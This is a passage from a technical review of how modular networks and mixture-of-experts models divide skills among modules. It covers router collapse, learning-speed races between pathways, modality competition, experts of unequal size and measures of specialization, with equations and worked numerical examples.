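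If the two modules start out identical, hᵢ equals gᵢ and training does not move the gate. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) analyses this case for two linear modules. At exact symmetry the output does not depend on the gate, and only small random differences in the initial weights, or noise in the gradients, break the tie. The amount of data also matters. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) cites an analysis by Kang and Oh in which modules stay unspecialised when there are few training examples and divide the inputs between them once the number passes a critical point. The paper's own simplified router shows hysteresis, meaning its state depends on its history as well as its current settings.

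### An efficient arrangement that networks did not find

*Modularity in a Connectionist Model of Morphology Acquisition* (Gasser, 1994) shows how the loop can affect an efficiency prediction. Gasser trained networks on words from artificial languages. A network received a word one speech sound at a time and had to identify its root, out of 30, and its inflections, such as a suffix that marks tense. In one language, the root *migon* took the suffix *a* or *i* and then *s* or *k*, which gave words like *migonik* and *migonas*.

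The two kinds of task interfere with each other. Identifying a prefix requires remembering only the first sound, while identifying the root works best when the network ignores that sound and follows all the others. In words with one inflection, networks with 15 hidden neurons reserved for each task did better on both tasks than networks that used all 30 neurons for both.

Gasser then used words with two inflections, so two modules had to share three tasks. Three arrangements use both modules: the two inflections can share one, or the root can share one with either inflection. He first wired each arrangement by hand. In all three languages he tested, networks identified roots best when the inflections shared a module and the root had its own. An inflection task needs only three neurons, but when it had access to 23, it spread over many of them and disturbed the root task.

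Gasser tested whether networks could find this arrangement by themselves. Each module had a gate for each task. The gates had no inputs, so each could only learn a constant, and an extra error term discouraged the network from assigning all the tasks to one module. With two modules and two tasks, the networks consistently gave each task its own module. With three tasks, and so six gates, the three arrangements appeared about equally often, as expected if efficiency had no influence.

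Gasser's explanation is that the inflection tasks were so much easier that they took over both modules early, before the root task relied strongly on either. The two inflections often settled in different modules, so the root task had to share a module with one of them.

He therefore gave the hard task a head start. For the first 80 passes through the training words the networks learned only to identify roots, and then training on the inflections began. He trained 20 networks for each language:

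| Language | Arrangement that suits the inflections | Networks where the inflections shared a module | The other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two suffixes | Inflections together | 20 of 20 | – |
| One prefix, one suffix | Any except root with suffix | 12 of 20 | 8 put the prefix with the root |
| Two prefixes | Little difference | 0 of 20 | 20 put the first prefix with the root |

By the time the inflections were introduced, the root task was firmly linked to one module, and the inflections no longer affected that link. Where each inflection went depended on how well the network could learn it there, and little on whether this harmed the root task. With two suffixes, the arrangement that was best for the root was also best for the inflections, so it always appeared. With a prefix and a suffix, the networks avoided only the arrangement that hurt performance on the suffix. With two prefixes,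 the networks learned the inflections about equally well in any module, so the inflections could end up in the root's module.

This explanation does not fully account for the last result. If it made no difference where the prefixes went, the 20 networks should have split between the possible arrangements, yet all of them put the first prefix with the root. Gasser's comparison of hand-wired networks must have missed whatever caused this. The experiment does show clearly that changing only the order of training can change where skills end up, and that a skill can stay in its module while sharing it with other skills.

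### When one module takes everything

In the extreme case, called collapse, one module handles nearly every kind of input. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens in networks whose router picks a single module at each step, so only the chosen module learns from the example.

Their example is a set of points scattered around two different straight lines. Each module can represent one line, so the ideal solution uses one module per line. But if one module happens to start closer to the points than the others, the router picks it for points from both lines, and training moves it to a compromise between them. This compromise fits the points poorly, but still better than the untrained modules, which now learn only when the router tries them at random. The router keeps preferring the first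 module because the others still fit badly after one example, even if they would fit very well after a hundred.

The router's estimates can also be out of date. A module may have improved by training on another kind of input, but the router's estimate for the present kind doesn't change until it sends the module that kind again. Rosenbaum and colleagues argue that this can lock in a choice that was right only when the router made it.

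They tested several ways of training the router on a photograph dataset with 100 classes, grouped so that each decision was among five. When the router didn't receive a photograph's group label, most of the methods either learned little or became stable only by collapsing. Two methods that estimate the value of each choice did learn while still using a variety of modules, but their accuracy stayed about 30% below that of networks whose routers received the label. With the label, the router has to learn only one choice per group instead of one for every possible pattern of activity. Other remedies include slowing the router's learning at the start, rewarding it for using a variety of modules, and adding a load-balancing loss, which prevented collapse in the image classifiers of *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026).

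Collapse can happen even when the data has clear divisions. *More Experts, Worse Dynamics* (2026) describes a network with four modules that reconstructs signals that switch between chaotic, oscillating and noisy stretches. The router sent most time steps to the same module regardless of the type of stretch, even though it was directly supervised in the first phase of training.

### Races between pathways

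Besides gates, differences in learning speed also create competition. As in the doubling network, the pathway that learns the answer fastest leaves the others little to learn. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) worked out the mathematics of this for gated deep linear networks in *The Neural Race Reduction*. In these networks, each layer computes only weighted sums, and gates switch whole pathways on or off for each input. The designer sets the gates by hand, so the theory predicts which pathway learns fastest but not how a network would learn its own gates.

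For a pathway with two layers of weights, starting from small weights, the strength a of the connection between one pattern in the input and one in the output follows

a(t) = (s/d) / (1 − (1 − s/(d·a₀)) · e^(−2st/τ))

Here s measures how strongly the input pattern and the output pattern go together in the examples that the pathway sees, d is the variance of the input pattern, a₀ is the initial strength, and τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate rises. The strength ends at s/d. Setting a to half of that gives the learning time, which for small a₀ is

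t ≈ (τ / 2s) · ln( s / (d·a₀) )

Doubling s roughly halves the time. The time depends only logarithmically on initial strength, so a moderately slower pathway needs a much greater initial strength to make up the difference.

A small example shows how the two trade off. Suppose two such pathways both add to one output, which should reach 1, and one of them receives a signal 0.8 times as strong as the other's. Each pathway's contribution then grows in proportion to its signal strength, its current size and the remaining error. The final division of the work depends on where they start:

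| Start of the faster pathway | Start of the slower pathway | Final share of the faster | Final share of the slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 59% | 41% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 79% | 21% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 23% | 77% |

When starting weights are smaller, the pathways compete for longer, so a difference in learning speed has more time to affect the outcome. In the last row, the slower pathway's tenfold head start outweighs the speed difference, and that pathway ends up handling most of the task.

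Saxe and colleagues used the theory to ask whether networks share pathways between tasks. Their example has M kinds of input and M kinds of output, and each of the M² tasks maps one kind of input to one kind of output. The network can use a separate pathway for each task or send several tasks through the same hidden layer. If P tasks share the hidden layer, it learns at a rate proportional to P/M², and the layers before and after it learn at a rate proportional to √P/M². With M = 10, sharing across all tasks makes the hidden layer learn 100 times as fast as it would with separate pathways, and the outer layers 10 times as fast. Shared pathways learn faster because every task that passes through them trains their weights, so the network ends up sharing them.

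In simulations, the shared pathways reliably dominated once training covered about 40% of the input–output pairs, and the networks could then handle pairs they had not been trained on. The same threshold appeared in tasks made from real images with rotated inputs and rearranged outputs. Networks learned a shared representation only when their initial weights were small, although those with large initial weights fitted their training pairs equally well.

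Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, extended the theory to ordinary ReLU networks, in which the activation function turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each neuron in such a network switches itself on or off, so the gates are not set by hand. Their simplest task has four points. The answer is positive if the first two coordinates differ in sign, and no flat boundary can separate the positive points from the negative ones using those two coordinates alone. But the third coordinate is Δ for the positive points and −Δ for the negative ones, so a flat boundary that uses it can separate them as long as Δ is above zero.

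They built one gated network for each solution and calculated the value of s for both:

flat boundary: s = Δ/2

sign rule: s = √(1/8 + Δ²/16)

The sign rule and the flat boundary have equal s at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. At Δ = 0.5, s is 0.375 for the sign rule and 0.25 for the flat boundary. At Δ = 1, it is 0.43 for the sign rule and 0.5 for the flat boundary. An ordinary ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons closely followed the faster of the two gated networks across the range of Δ. Below 0.82, it therefore learned a curved or bent boundary even though a simpler, flat one was available.

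A larger task gave a similar result. The network had to output an object's properties, some of which were fixed and some of which varied across three contexts. Jarvis and colleagues found one group of neurons that was active in all three contexts and three further groups that were each active in two. No neurons served only one context, as they would in the natural design of one module per context. They proved that this arrangement learns faster than any other that a network of this kind can implement. The overlap grew as contexts were added, and with five, each specialized group was active in four. Faster learning can therefore favor less specialization, even in a task that seems suited to it.

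### Competition between inputs

Networks that combine different kinds of input, or modalities, usually have a separate encoder for each, so the competing pathways here are actual modules. Huang, Lin and colleagues (*Modality Competition*, 2022) studied a simplified network that adds the outputs of two one-layer encoders. They proved that for each class of examples, one encoder usually learns the relevant feature while the other barely gets beyond its random starting point.

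Let Γ be how well an encoder's best neuron for some class matches the feature it needs. Early in training each step changes it by roughly

Γ ← Γ + η · A · Γ^(q−1)

where η is the learning rate, A depends on the strength of the signal, and q is at least 3 because of the activation function they chose. With q = 3, growth is proportional to the square of Γ. If two encoders with the same A start at 0.011 and 0.010, then by the time the leader reaches 1 the other has only reached about 0.10. A lead of 10% has become tenfold. The winner then reduces the loss, and the other encoder stays near its starting level until training has almost converged.

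A stronger signal improves a modality's chances, but the weaker modality can still win if its random initial weights match its feature better. Huang and colleagues proved that the weaker modality's probability of winning does not vanish even when the difference in strength is extreme. In their experiment on classifying items from images and text, the image encoder from the jointly trained network scored zero on some classes that an encoder trained on images alone recognised fairly well.

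Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* that networks rely on whichever modality is fastest to learn from. They measured the fraction of its accuracy that each branch of a network loses when it no longer receives information from the other modality. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth video, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth information, while the depth branch lost 1% without colour information.

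The most informative control gave both branches the same input. Many of these networks still relied mainly on one branch, but either branch was equally likely to dominate, and the average imbalance over many runs was about zero. When the inputs differed, the average shifted toward one branch by 0.1 to 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. So chance alone can make a single network rely mainly on one branch, and differences between the modalities make one of the branches dominate more often. A prediction about which encoder will dominate can therefore be right on average but wrong for a particular run.

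Giving extra training to the input a network learns from more slowly can change which input it relies on. Wu and colleagues trained networks on pairs of digit images, one grey and one coloured, in which the colour nearly determined the answer during training but not in the test. A network that saw only the grey images reached 99% accuracy, while one trained on both reached 45%. When the researchers tracked how fast the network learned from each input and gave the slower one extra training steps, accuracy rose to 91%. The same method added only about one percentage point or less on the other two datasets, where the ordinary networks had less room to improve.

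How the outputs are combined also matters. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) tested encoders after joint training on videos of human actions. The encoder for optical flow, which captures motion, reached 7.7% accuracy when an attention mechanism combined the encoders and 65.0% under a method that rebalances the gradients. The encoder for ordinary video frames stayed between 73% and 76% under every method tested.

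Sometimes no module learns the skill. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) trained networks with three encoders on image data divided unequally among the modalities. In the most unequal case, an encoder trained alone on the strongest modality reached 74.4%, but its counterpart in the joint network reached only 2.6%, and the other two did little better. The paper's explanation is that the joint network had fitted all its training examples before any of the encoders had learned useful features. If so, too little training error remained for the encoders to learn from. With less unequal divisions, the encoders with more data did better, as expected if the module that learns a skill first keeps it.

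### When the fastest module is not the most efficient

If efficiency means fast learning, the efficiency argument is just a prediction about which module wins the race to learn the skill. It differs from the race explanation only if efficiency means fewer parameters, less computation or smaller weights, and even then the two often make the same prediction. In the doubling example, module B learned faster and also needed smaller weights. A shared pathway learns faster than separate ones and also uses fewer parameters. Correct predictions in cases like these can't show which explanation is right.

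Speed and efficiency favor different solutions in the four-point task below Δ = 0.82, where the network learned the faster solution instead of the simpler one. They also conflict in Gasser's networks, where the easy tasks localized first, in places that worsened performance on the hard task. In grokking, the network first learns the faster solution and later switches to the more efficient one.

Such a late change depends on what still acts on the network after the error is nearly gone. Weight decay can move a skill, as it did in the doubling example, but a penalty on weights doesn't always undo an early lead. When Wu and colleagues added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, their networks became more lopsided. This makes sense if one modality is enough to fit the training data, because shutting down the other encoder then reduces the penalty without worsening the fit.

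Early divisions of labor can also weaken without disappearing. In the network studied in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), the router quickly began sending different categories of input to different experts, and this pattern held for several epochs (passes through the data). After the eighth epoch, it weakened in every layer with a router, and the work spread more evenly among the experts.

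It is hardest for a skill to move to another module late in training when the router selects only one module at a time. Weight decay may weaken the selected module and let a little error return, but only that module receives a gradient to correct it. A module that could perform the skill with smaller weights cannot take over if the router never selects it.

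## Do easy tasks go to small modules and hard tasks to large ones?

If a capability settles in the module where it needs the fewest resources, a network with modules of unequal size should put easy tasks in the small modules and keep the large ones for hard tasks. Researchers tried this with a small gated network in 1990 and with language models from 2024. The outcome depends heavily on whether training penalizes the use of large modules or limits their availability.

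### An expert with no hidden layer

Jacobs and Jordan gave their gated network the "what" and "where" tasks of Rueckl and colleagues. The network had three experts, with 36, 18 and 0 hidden neurons. Each expert received the image and a label for the current task. The gate received only the label, so it had only two choices to learn, one for each task.

An expert without hidden neurons can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, which limits it to linearly separable tasks. A task is linearly separable if, for each possible answer, some weighted sum of the inputs is above a threshold when that answer is right and below it otherwise. With two pixels, "at least one is on" is linearly separable, because the sum of the pixels is above 0.5 whenever at least one is on and below 0.5 otherwise. "Exactly one is on" is not linearly separable, because the weighted sum is zero when both pixels are off,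 so the threshold must be above zero. Each pixel alone must push the sum over that threshold, so both together also push it over, which gives the wrong answer.

With these images, "where" is linearly separable and "what" is not. Jacobs and Jordan report that the expert without hidden neurons always learned "where" and one of the two larger experts learned "what", although a single large expert could have learned both tasks, or the two large experts could have learned one each. They do not give the number of runs.

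The smallest expert cannot learn "what", so that task had to go to a larger one. The assignment of "where" is informative because all three experts could learn it, and it went to the smallest. If the experts were fully connected, the smallest had 225 weights between the 25 pixels and the nine outputs, while the others had 612 and 1,224.

But the smallest expert may also have learned "where" fastest. In the linear networks of the previous section, a pathway with two layers of weights starts slowly because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's small weights. With s = d = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, it takes about 3.5τ to reach half its final strength, while a single layer takes about 0.7τ. Jacobs and Jordan's experts were not linear, but a similar head start, enlarged by the gate, would produce their result even if size had no influence of its own. They could have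 tested this by lowering the smallest expert's learning rate until it lost its head start, but did not. They also do not report whether the expert with 18 or 36 hidden neurons won "what", which would have been informative.

### Charging for size

In a mixture-of-experts language model, each expert is usually a small network with one hidden layer. The width of that layer determines how many parameters the expert has and how much computation it uses per token. Nearly all such models have experts of equal width. In *HMoE*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead gave each mixture-of-experts layer eight experts with widths in the ratio 9 : 11 : 13 : 15 : 17 : 19 : 21 : 23.

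They first trained this model on the prediction loss alone. The router chose the larger experts most often and rarely used the smaller ones, and the model did no better than one with experts of equal size. The comparison was not quite even, because only the model with equal experts had a load-balancing loss. Still, we should expect a preference for large experts when the loss doesn't penalize computation, because training then favors sending even easy tokens to a wide expert that predicts them slightly better.

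Sorting tokens by difficulty can require a penalty or a quota on the large expert, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an easy token has a loss of 0.12 in a small expert and 0.10 in a large one, and a hard token has losses of 2.6 and 2.0. Minimizing loss alone would send both to the large expert. With a penalty of 0.1 for using the large expert, the easy token moves to the small one and the hard token stays. A quota has the same effect. If the large expert can take only one token, the total loss is 2.12 when it takes the hard one and 2.70 when it takes the easy one.

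In both cases, the choice of expert should depend on how much a larger one lowers the token's loss, not on how hard the token is. The first character of a random password might have a loss of 4.0 in either expert, so it should go to the small one even though it is the hardest of the three tokens.

Wang and colleagues introduced a charge of this kind, which they call the parameter penalty:

L = N · Σᵢ Mᵢ · Pᵢ, where Mᵢ = (share of tokens that use expert i) × (hidden width of expert i)

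N is the number of experts and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i. If all widths are equal, the penalty is an ordinary load-balancing loss, apart from a constant factor. If they differ, the penalty is lowest when each expert's share of the tokens is inversely proportional to its width, assuming that this share follows the expert's probability. For the eight widths above, the smallest expert would get about 20% of the tokens and the largest about 8%. The prediction loss pushes tokens that gain a lot from width toward the larger experts.

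With the penalty, use of the smaller experts rose during training and use of the larger ones fell. A standard load-balancing loss had not stopped the preference for large experts. In the larger of two model sizes, the best version used 0.68 billion parameters per token and averaged 46.5% accuracy on six benchmarks. A model with equal-sized experts, the same routing method and the same amount of training computation used 1.23 billion parameters per token and averaged 45.6%. Wang and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the shift towards small experts.

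However, when the expert widths doubled from 1 up to 128, the model did worse than with the narrower range, and the smallest experts were barely used even though the penalty favored them. Wang and colleagues conclude that these experts were too small to be useful.

### Giving every expert a share of the work

*Mixture of Diverse Size Experts* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a standard load-balancing loss, with no penalty for using larger experts. This loss pushes all experts towards equal use, so it works like the quota in the example. The eight experts had hidden widths between 0.5 and 4.5 times the input width, and each token used two of them.

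They then looked at 180 difficult tokens, defined as those with a loss above 2.0 in a comparison model with equal-sized experts, where the average loss was 1.05. One of the three larger experts was the first choice for these tokens 6,215 times, and one of the three smaller experts was the first choice 3,085 times. These figures count each occurrence of a token eight times, once for each layer. Including the two middle-sized experts, the total of 12,032 first choices comes from 1,504 occurrences, so the sample is much smaller than the figures suggest.

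The twofold difference would mean little if all tokens favoured the larger experts, but they did not. Adding up the routing counts that Sun and colleagues publish for the last pass through the data gives 569 million first choices for the three larger experts and 606 million for the three smaller ones. The comparison by size is less tidy:

| Expert's width relative to the input | Share of difficult tokens' first choices | Share of all tokens' first choices |
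|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 13.0% | 12.8% |
| 4.0 | 19.2% | 11.7% |
| 3.0 | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| 2.5 (two experts together) | 22.7% | 24.9% |
| 2.0 | 11.3% | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 13.2% |

The router clearly sent difficult tokens away from the two smallest experts. But the largest expert's share of difficult tokens was hardly higher than its share of all tokens, and the whole surplus went to the experts of width 3 and 4. In the second layer, the router sent difficult tokens to larger experts more often than to smaller ones, by 1,121 to 100. In the third layer, it sent them to smaller experts more often, by 753 to 553. Including each token's second-choice expert lowers the overall ratio of larger to smaller from 2.0 to about 1.3.

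Sun and colleagues also report that loss fell most on the hardest tokens when experts differed in size. It fell by an average of 0.58 on tokens with a loss above 2.0 in the comparison model, and by 0.18 on those above 1.05. Some of this drop would occur with any second model, because tokens chosen for their high loss in one model usually have a lower loss in another.

The two papers report different results when there is no penalty for size. Wang and colleagues found that large experts dominated even with load balancing. In Sun and colleagues' earliest counts, smaller experts received more tokens than larger ones. The distribution later became more even, but in the first layer the smallest expert still received the most tokens at the end of training. The papers used different ranges of expert widths, different data and different routers, and neither tests which of these differences matters.

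Both papers report better accuracy from mixed sizes. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, found no such gain in a study of more than 2,000 training runs. They combined two pools of experts, one with experts twice as wide as the other's, and matched the computation per token. Their results fell between or near those of the closest models with equally sized experts.

This is good evidence that unequal sizes do not help by themselves, but weak evidence about where hard tokens go. Each pool had its own router and a fixed number of active experts per token, such as one wide expert and two narrow ones. Li and colleagues regard this as equivalent to having a single router. But every token had to use the same number of wide experts, so the model could not sort tokens by the expert size they needed.

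### Letting the amount of computation vary

Most recent work keeps the experts the same size and varies how many of them each token uses. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common aim as separating the choice of experts from the choice of how much computation to use.

One method is to include experts that do almost no computation. *MoE++* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adds three such types to the ordinary experts. One outputs zero, one copies its input, and one mixes the input with a learned constant vector. Each token still goes to two experts, but one or both can be of these types.

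A weight τ in the load-balancing loss determines how often tokens take the cheap option. With F ordinary experts and Z cheap ones, the expected computation, as a share of what an ordinary model uses, is

τF / (τF + Z)

With 16 ordinary and 4 low-compute experts, this is 80% at τ = 1, 75% at τ = 0.75 and 29% at τ = 0.1. A one-billion-parameter model with that mix of experts averaged 47.2 on nine benchmarks at τ = 1 and 45.8 at τ = 0.1. The designer therefore sets the total computation, and training determines which tokens get it.

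LongCat-Flash, a 560-billion-parameter language model from the Chinese company Meituan, uses the same idea. A post by LMSYS (2025) on running the model lists 512 ordinary experts and 256 that do no computation. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the model tends to use too few of the latter unless constrained. This is consistent with the model that Wang and colleagues trained without a penalty, which used large experts more.

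Meituan's remedy works outside the loss. The router adds a bias to each ordinary expert's score when it chooses experts, and after every training step a controller changes that bias by

Δbᵢ = μ · (target share of expert i − actual share of expert i)

where μ sets the speed of adjustment. If tokens use ordinary experts too often, the biases fall and the zero-computation experts win more places. The controller kept the average within 1% of eight ordinary experts per token. The number for individual tokens varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of about three. In a smaller test, a model with a variable number of ordinary experts reached a lower loss than one that always used eight, at the same average computation.

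Another method, which Wang and colleagues also tested, is top-p routing. The router adds experts from most to least probable until their combined probability passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.6. At that threshold, a token with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 uses one expert, and a token with 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 uses two. Wang and colleagues found that the number of experts tended to grow during training, so they added a loss term that rewards concentrated probabilities. *DynaMoE* (2026) also varies the number of experts by token, and a typical setting averages about 2.4 experts out of eight, compared with the usual fixed two.

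Zhuang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LD-MoLE*, let the network learn the number itself. They adapted existing language models to new tasks by adding eight small experts. Expert i has a score uᵢ, and its weight in the output is

pᵢ = max(0, (uᵢ − t) / (1 − λ))

where t is whatever value makes the weights add up to 1, and a small network predicts λ for each token. With scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, λ = 0.7 gives all the weight to the first expert. At λ = 0 the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and at λ = −1 they are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10.

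Zhuang and colleagues' main models had a load-balancing loss but no penalty for using more experts, and the number of experts used still varied from token to token. This is an exception to the idea that sorting requires a penalty or a quota. One possible reason is that the weights must add up to 1, so each extra expert dilutes the others. That can't be the whole explanation, because the weights in top-p routing also add up to 1, and there the number of experts grew. When Zhuang and colleagues added a penalty, aiming for at most two experts per token, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 84.6% to between 84.0% and 83.1%, depending on the penalty's strength.

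### Which tokens receive more

In Wang and colleagues' model with the size penalty, the tokens most typical of the smallest expert were words like "the", "such" and "your". Medium-sized experts had words with a clear meaning, such as "valley" and "war", and the largest had word fragments, such as "och". Harder tokens used large experts more often, and these experts were more specialized. All tokens used the small experts, which seem to have learned something generally useful.

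Jin and colleagues used a weighted balancing loss that limits the use of ordinary experts. They found that verbs used many of these experts ("touch" averaged 1.77 out of a possible two across layers), while nouns used a moderate number. In LongCat-Flash, where the controller fixes the average number used, function words, numbers and punctuation received less computation than other tokens in the first layer. The pattern was weaker in the last layer, although in one Chinese text the tokens just before punctuation marks tended to receive less computation there.

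It is often unclear which tokens are easy, so these results may not show that easy tokens go to modules that use less compute. Wang and colleagues suggest that word fragments go to large experts because they are ambiguous and therefore hard. Jin and colleagues describe fragments such as "icken" as semantically meaningless, which could equally be a reason to give them little compute. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by using the loss to define difficulty, but only for a small sample.

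Frequency is another possible explanation. Words like "the" and punctuation marks are among the most common tokens, so a small expert trains on many examples of them. Zhuang and colleagues found that among the 200 most common tokens in their data, the more frequent ones used fewer experts. However, many of these tokens came from the prompts, and the training loss covers only the answers. The network may use few experts for them because it does not have to predict them, rather than because they are easy.

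Differences between whole tasks are small or hard to interpret. On ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy part and a challenge part, Wang and colleagues' model used 21.09% of its expert parameters on the challenge part and 20.23% on the easy part. Jin and colleagues' model also used more ordinary experts on the challenge part, but they warn that simpler tasks do not always use fewer. LongCat-Flash spent more computation on English tokens than on Chinese or mathematical ones. Mathematics that is hard for a human reader can still consist largely of numbers, which receive little computation in LongCat-Flash's first layer.

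## Do modules divide the work along the lines found in the data?

Nobody knows the right way to divide ordinary text between experts, so it is hard to judge a router that separates verbs from word fragments. Artificial data avoids this problem because an experimenter can generate every example from one of several known rules, give the network one module per rule, and check whether each module specializes in a different rule.

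### Data made from known rules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, ran this test on about 20,000 models. In their simplest task, the input is two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that identifies the rule. The right answer is

y = α_c · x₁ + β_c · x₂

where each rule has its own α and β. Rule 1 might be 2x₁ − x₂ and rule 2 might be x₁ + 3x₂. Similar tasks suited attention layers and recurrent networks. In half of the experiments the network had to predict y itself, and in the other half only its sign.

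They compared four types of model, which differ in how much the experimenter reveals about the division:

| Model | How it produces an answer |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | One large network receives the numbers and the label |
| Modular | Each module receives both and gives an answer and a confidence score, and the scores determine each answer's weight in the sum |
| Modular-op | As above, but the weights depend only on the label |
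| GT-Modular ("ground truth") | The experimenter sets the weights, so that each rule always uses its own module |

With enough capacity, each model in the table can compute everything the models below it can. The modular network can therefore produce the perfect division if it learns to base its confidence scores on the label.

To see how close a network comes, one can tabulate the average weight of each module under each rule. Here is a made-up example with four rules:

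| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mittal and colleagues' worst-case collapse measure looks at the least used module:

collapse = 1 − R · (average weight of the least used module)

where R is the number of rules, all equally common. Module 3 has an average weight of 0, so collapse is 1, the maximum. The alignment measure is the distance between the table and the nearest perfect assignment, in which every row and every column has a single 1. In the example, the nearest assignment gives rule 3 to module 3. The absolute differences add up to 0.2 for each of the first two rows, 2 for the third and 0 for the fourth, or 2.4 in total. Dividing by 8, the largest possible difference between two such tables, gives 0.30, and a perfect division would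 give 0.

Both measures are necessary. If all sixteen entries were 0.25, there would be no collapse, but the alignment score would be 0.75, because every module would work equally on every rule.

Mittal and colleagues varied the number of rules from 2 to 32 and the size of the models. They repeated each setting with five sets of rules and five random starts, and generated new examples at every step so that no network could run short of data. The models with the perfect division built in did best in most comparisons and also learned faster. Their advantage was large with many rules and small with few. Ordinary modular networks usually beat monolithic ones, though often only slightly, and with few rules a monolithic network was sometimes better.

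The modular networks did not find the perfect division, and both collapse and misalignment grew with the number of rules. Basing the weights on the label alone helped somewhat, so part of the difficulty was that x₁ and x₂ made it harder for the network to use the label. But even networks that used only the label to set the weights fell well short of the perfect division.

This failure counts against the efficiency argument more than a wrong guess about which division is most efficient would, because training tries to reduce error and still missed the right division, which led to lower error. The feedback loop between gate and modules would explain this, since a module that gets ahead on two rules can keep both. But Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each model or add a load-balancing loss, so a designer could probably get closer to the perfect division than they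 did.

### Two digits and one bit

In Béna and Goodman's two-module network, the natural division of work is for each module to recognise the digit it sees and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

The 2025 experiments tested whether training finds this division, using modules of 25 neurons, which are just large enough for the task. With 625 possible links in each direction, Q, the measure of structural modularity, takes these values:

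| Share of possible links present (p) | Links in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

At a Q of 0.41, which researchers would normally consider very modular, probing, ablation and correlation all showed that the modules were only weakly specialized. Specialization rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. This seems to be because specialization depends on how much information the links can carry, whereas Q measures how they are distributed. As the table shows, cutting 62 links to one raises Q by only 0.09, although 62 links, each carrying a graded signal, can transmit far more than one bit.

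The number of links between the modules mattered most when each module received only its own digit. When both modules received both digits, the number of links mattered less and the size of the modules mattered more. The modules then specialized, though less strongly, once they were too small for either to recognize both digits. Because modules that small couldn't do otherwise, the result doesn't show that training favours a division of labour. Nothing discouraged larger modules from each learning both digits.

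Networks also specialized more when both modules fed a shared readout, and more still when a narrow bottleneck preceded it. In another design, each module had its own readout and the more confident one determined the answer. In those networks, one module often came to make all the decisions while the other supplied it with information. The deciding module needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialized. Béna and Goodman point out that deciding and supplying information are also separate jobs, which their measures don't detect.

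Specialization also depends on the data. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits match more often than chance, the modules specialized less as the correlation rose. Knowing one digit then gives a lot of information about the other, which leaves less work to divide. The modules specialized more when they received letters from two different sets, since learning to recognise one set helps less with the other.

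The same module can also be specialized at one moment and not at the next. These networks are recurrent, so they process each example over several time steps, and the experimenters probed them at every step. With unchanging pictures and many links between modules, specialization dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level, because the first exchange had already passed on all the available information. When the experimenters added fresh noise to the pictures at each step, specialization kept falling, because each exchange brought new information.

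In a third version, each digit appeared out of the noise at a random time. If only the left digit was visible, the right-hand module began to specialize in it too. Once the right digit appeared, the module switched to that digit, then gradually lost its specialization as information from the other side accumulated. These changes happened faster with more links. A specialization score for such a network therefore depends on when the experimenter measures it.

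### When separate neurons use less energy

Béna and Goodman varied the resources available but did not charge the networks for using them. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when a charge for activity makes separation the cheaper solution. Their theory concerns individual neurons in a small linear network. The network encodes several variables s, called sources, as neural activities z, and must recover the sources perfectly from those activities:

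z = W_in · s + b_in

s = W_out · z + b_out

No activity may be negative, and there are more neurons than sources. Among all the codes that satisfy these conditions, the best one has the lowest value of

(average of ‖z‖²) + λ · (‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

which is the average squared activity plus λ times the squared size of the weights. A code is modular if each neuron depends on at most one source.

The result depends on the bias, the constant that a neuron adds to keep its activity from going negative. Suppose there are two sources, and compare a separate code with a mixed one:

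separate: s₁ + b and s₂ + b

mixed: (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + b and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + b

Both codes allow perfect recovery, and their weights have the same total size. Only the activity differs. If the combinations listed in each row are equally common, the costs are:

| Combinations of s₁ and s₂ in the data | Bias, separate | Bias, mixed | Energy, separate | Energy, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 | 4 | 6 |
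| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1 | 0.71 | 3 | 2 |

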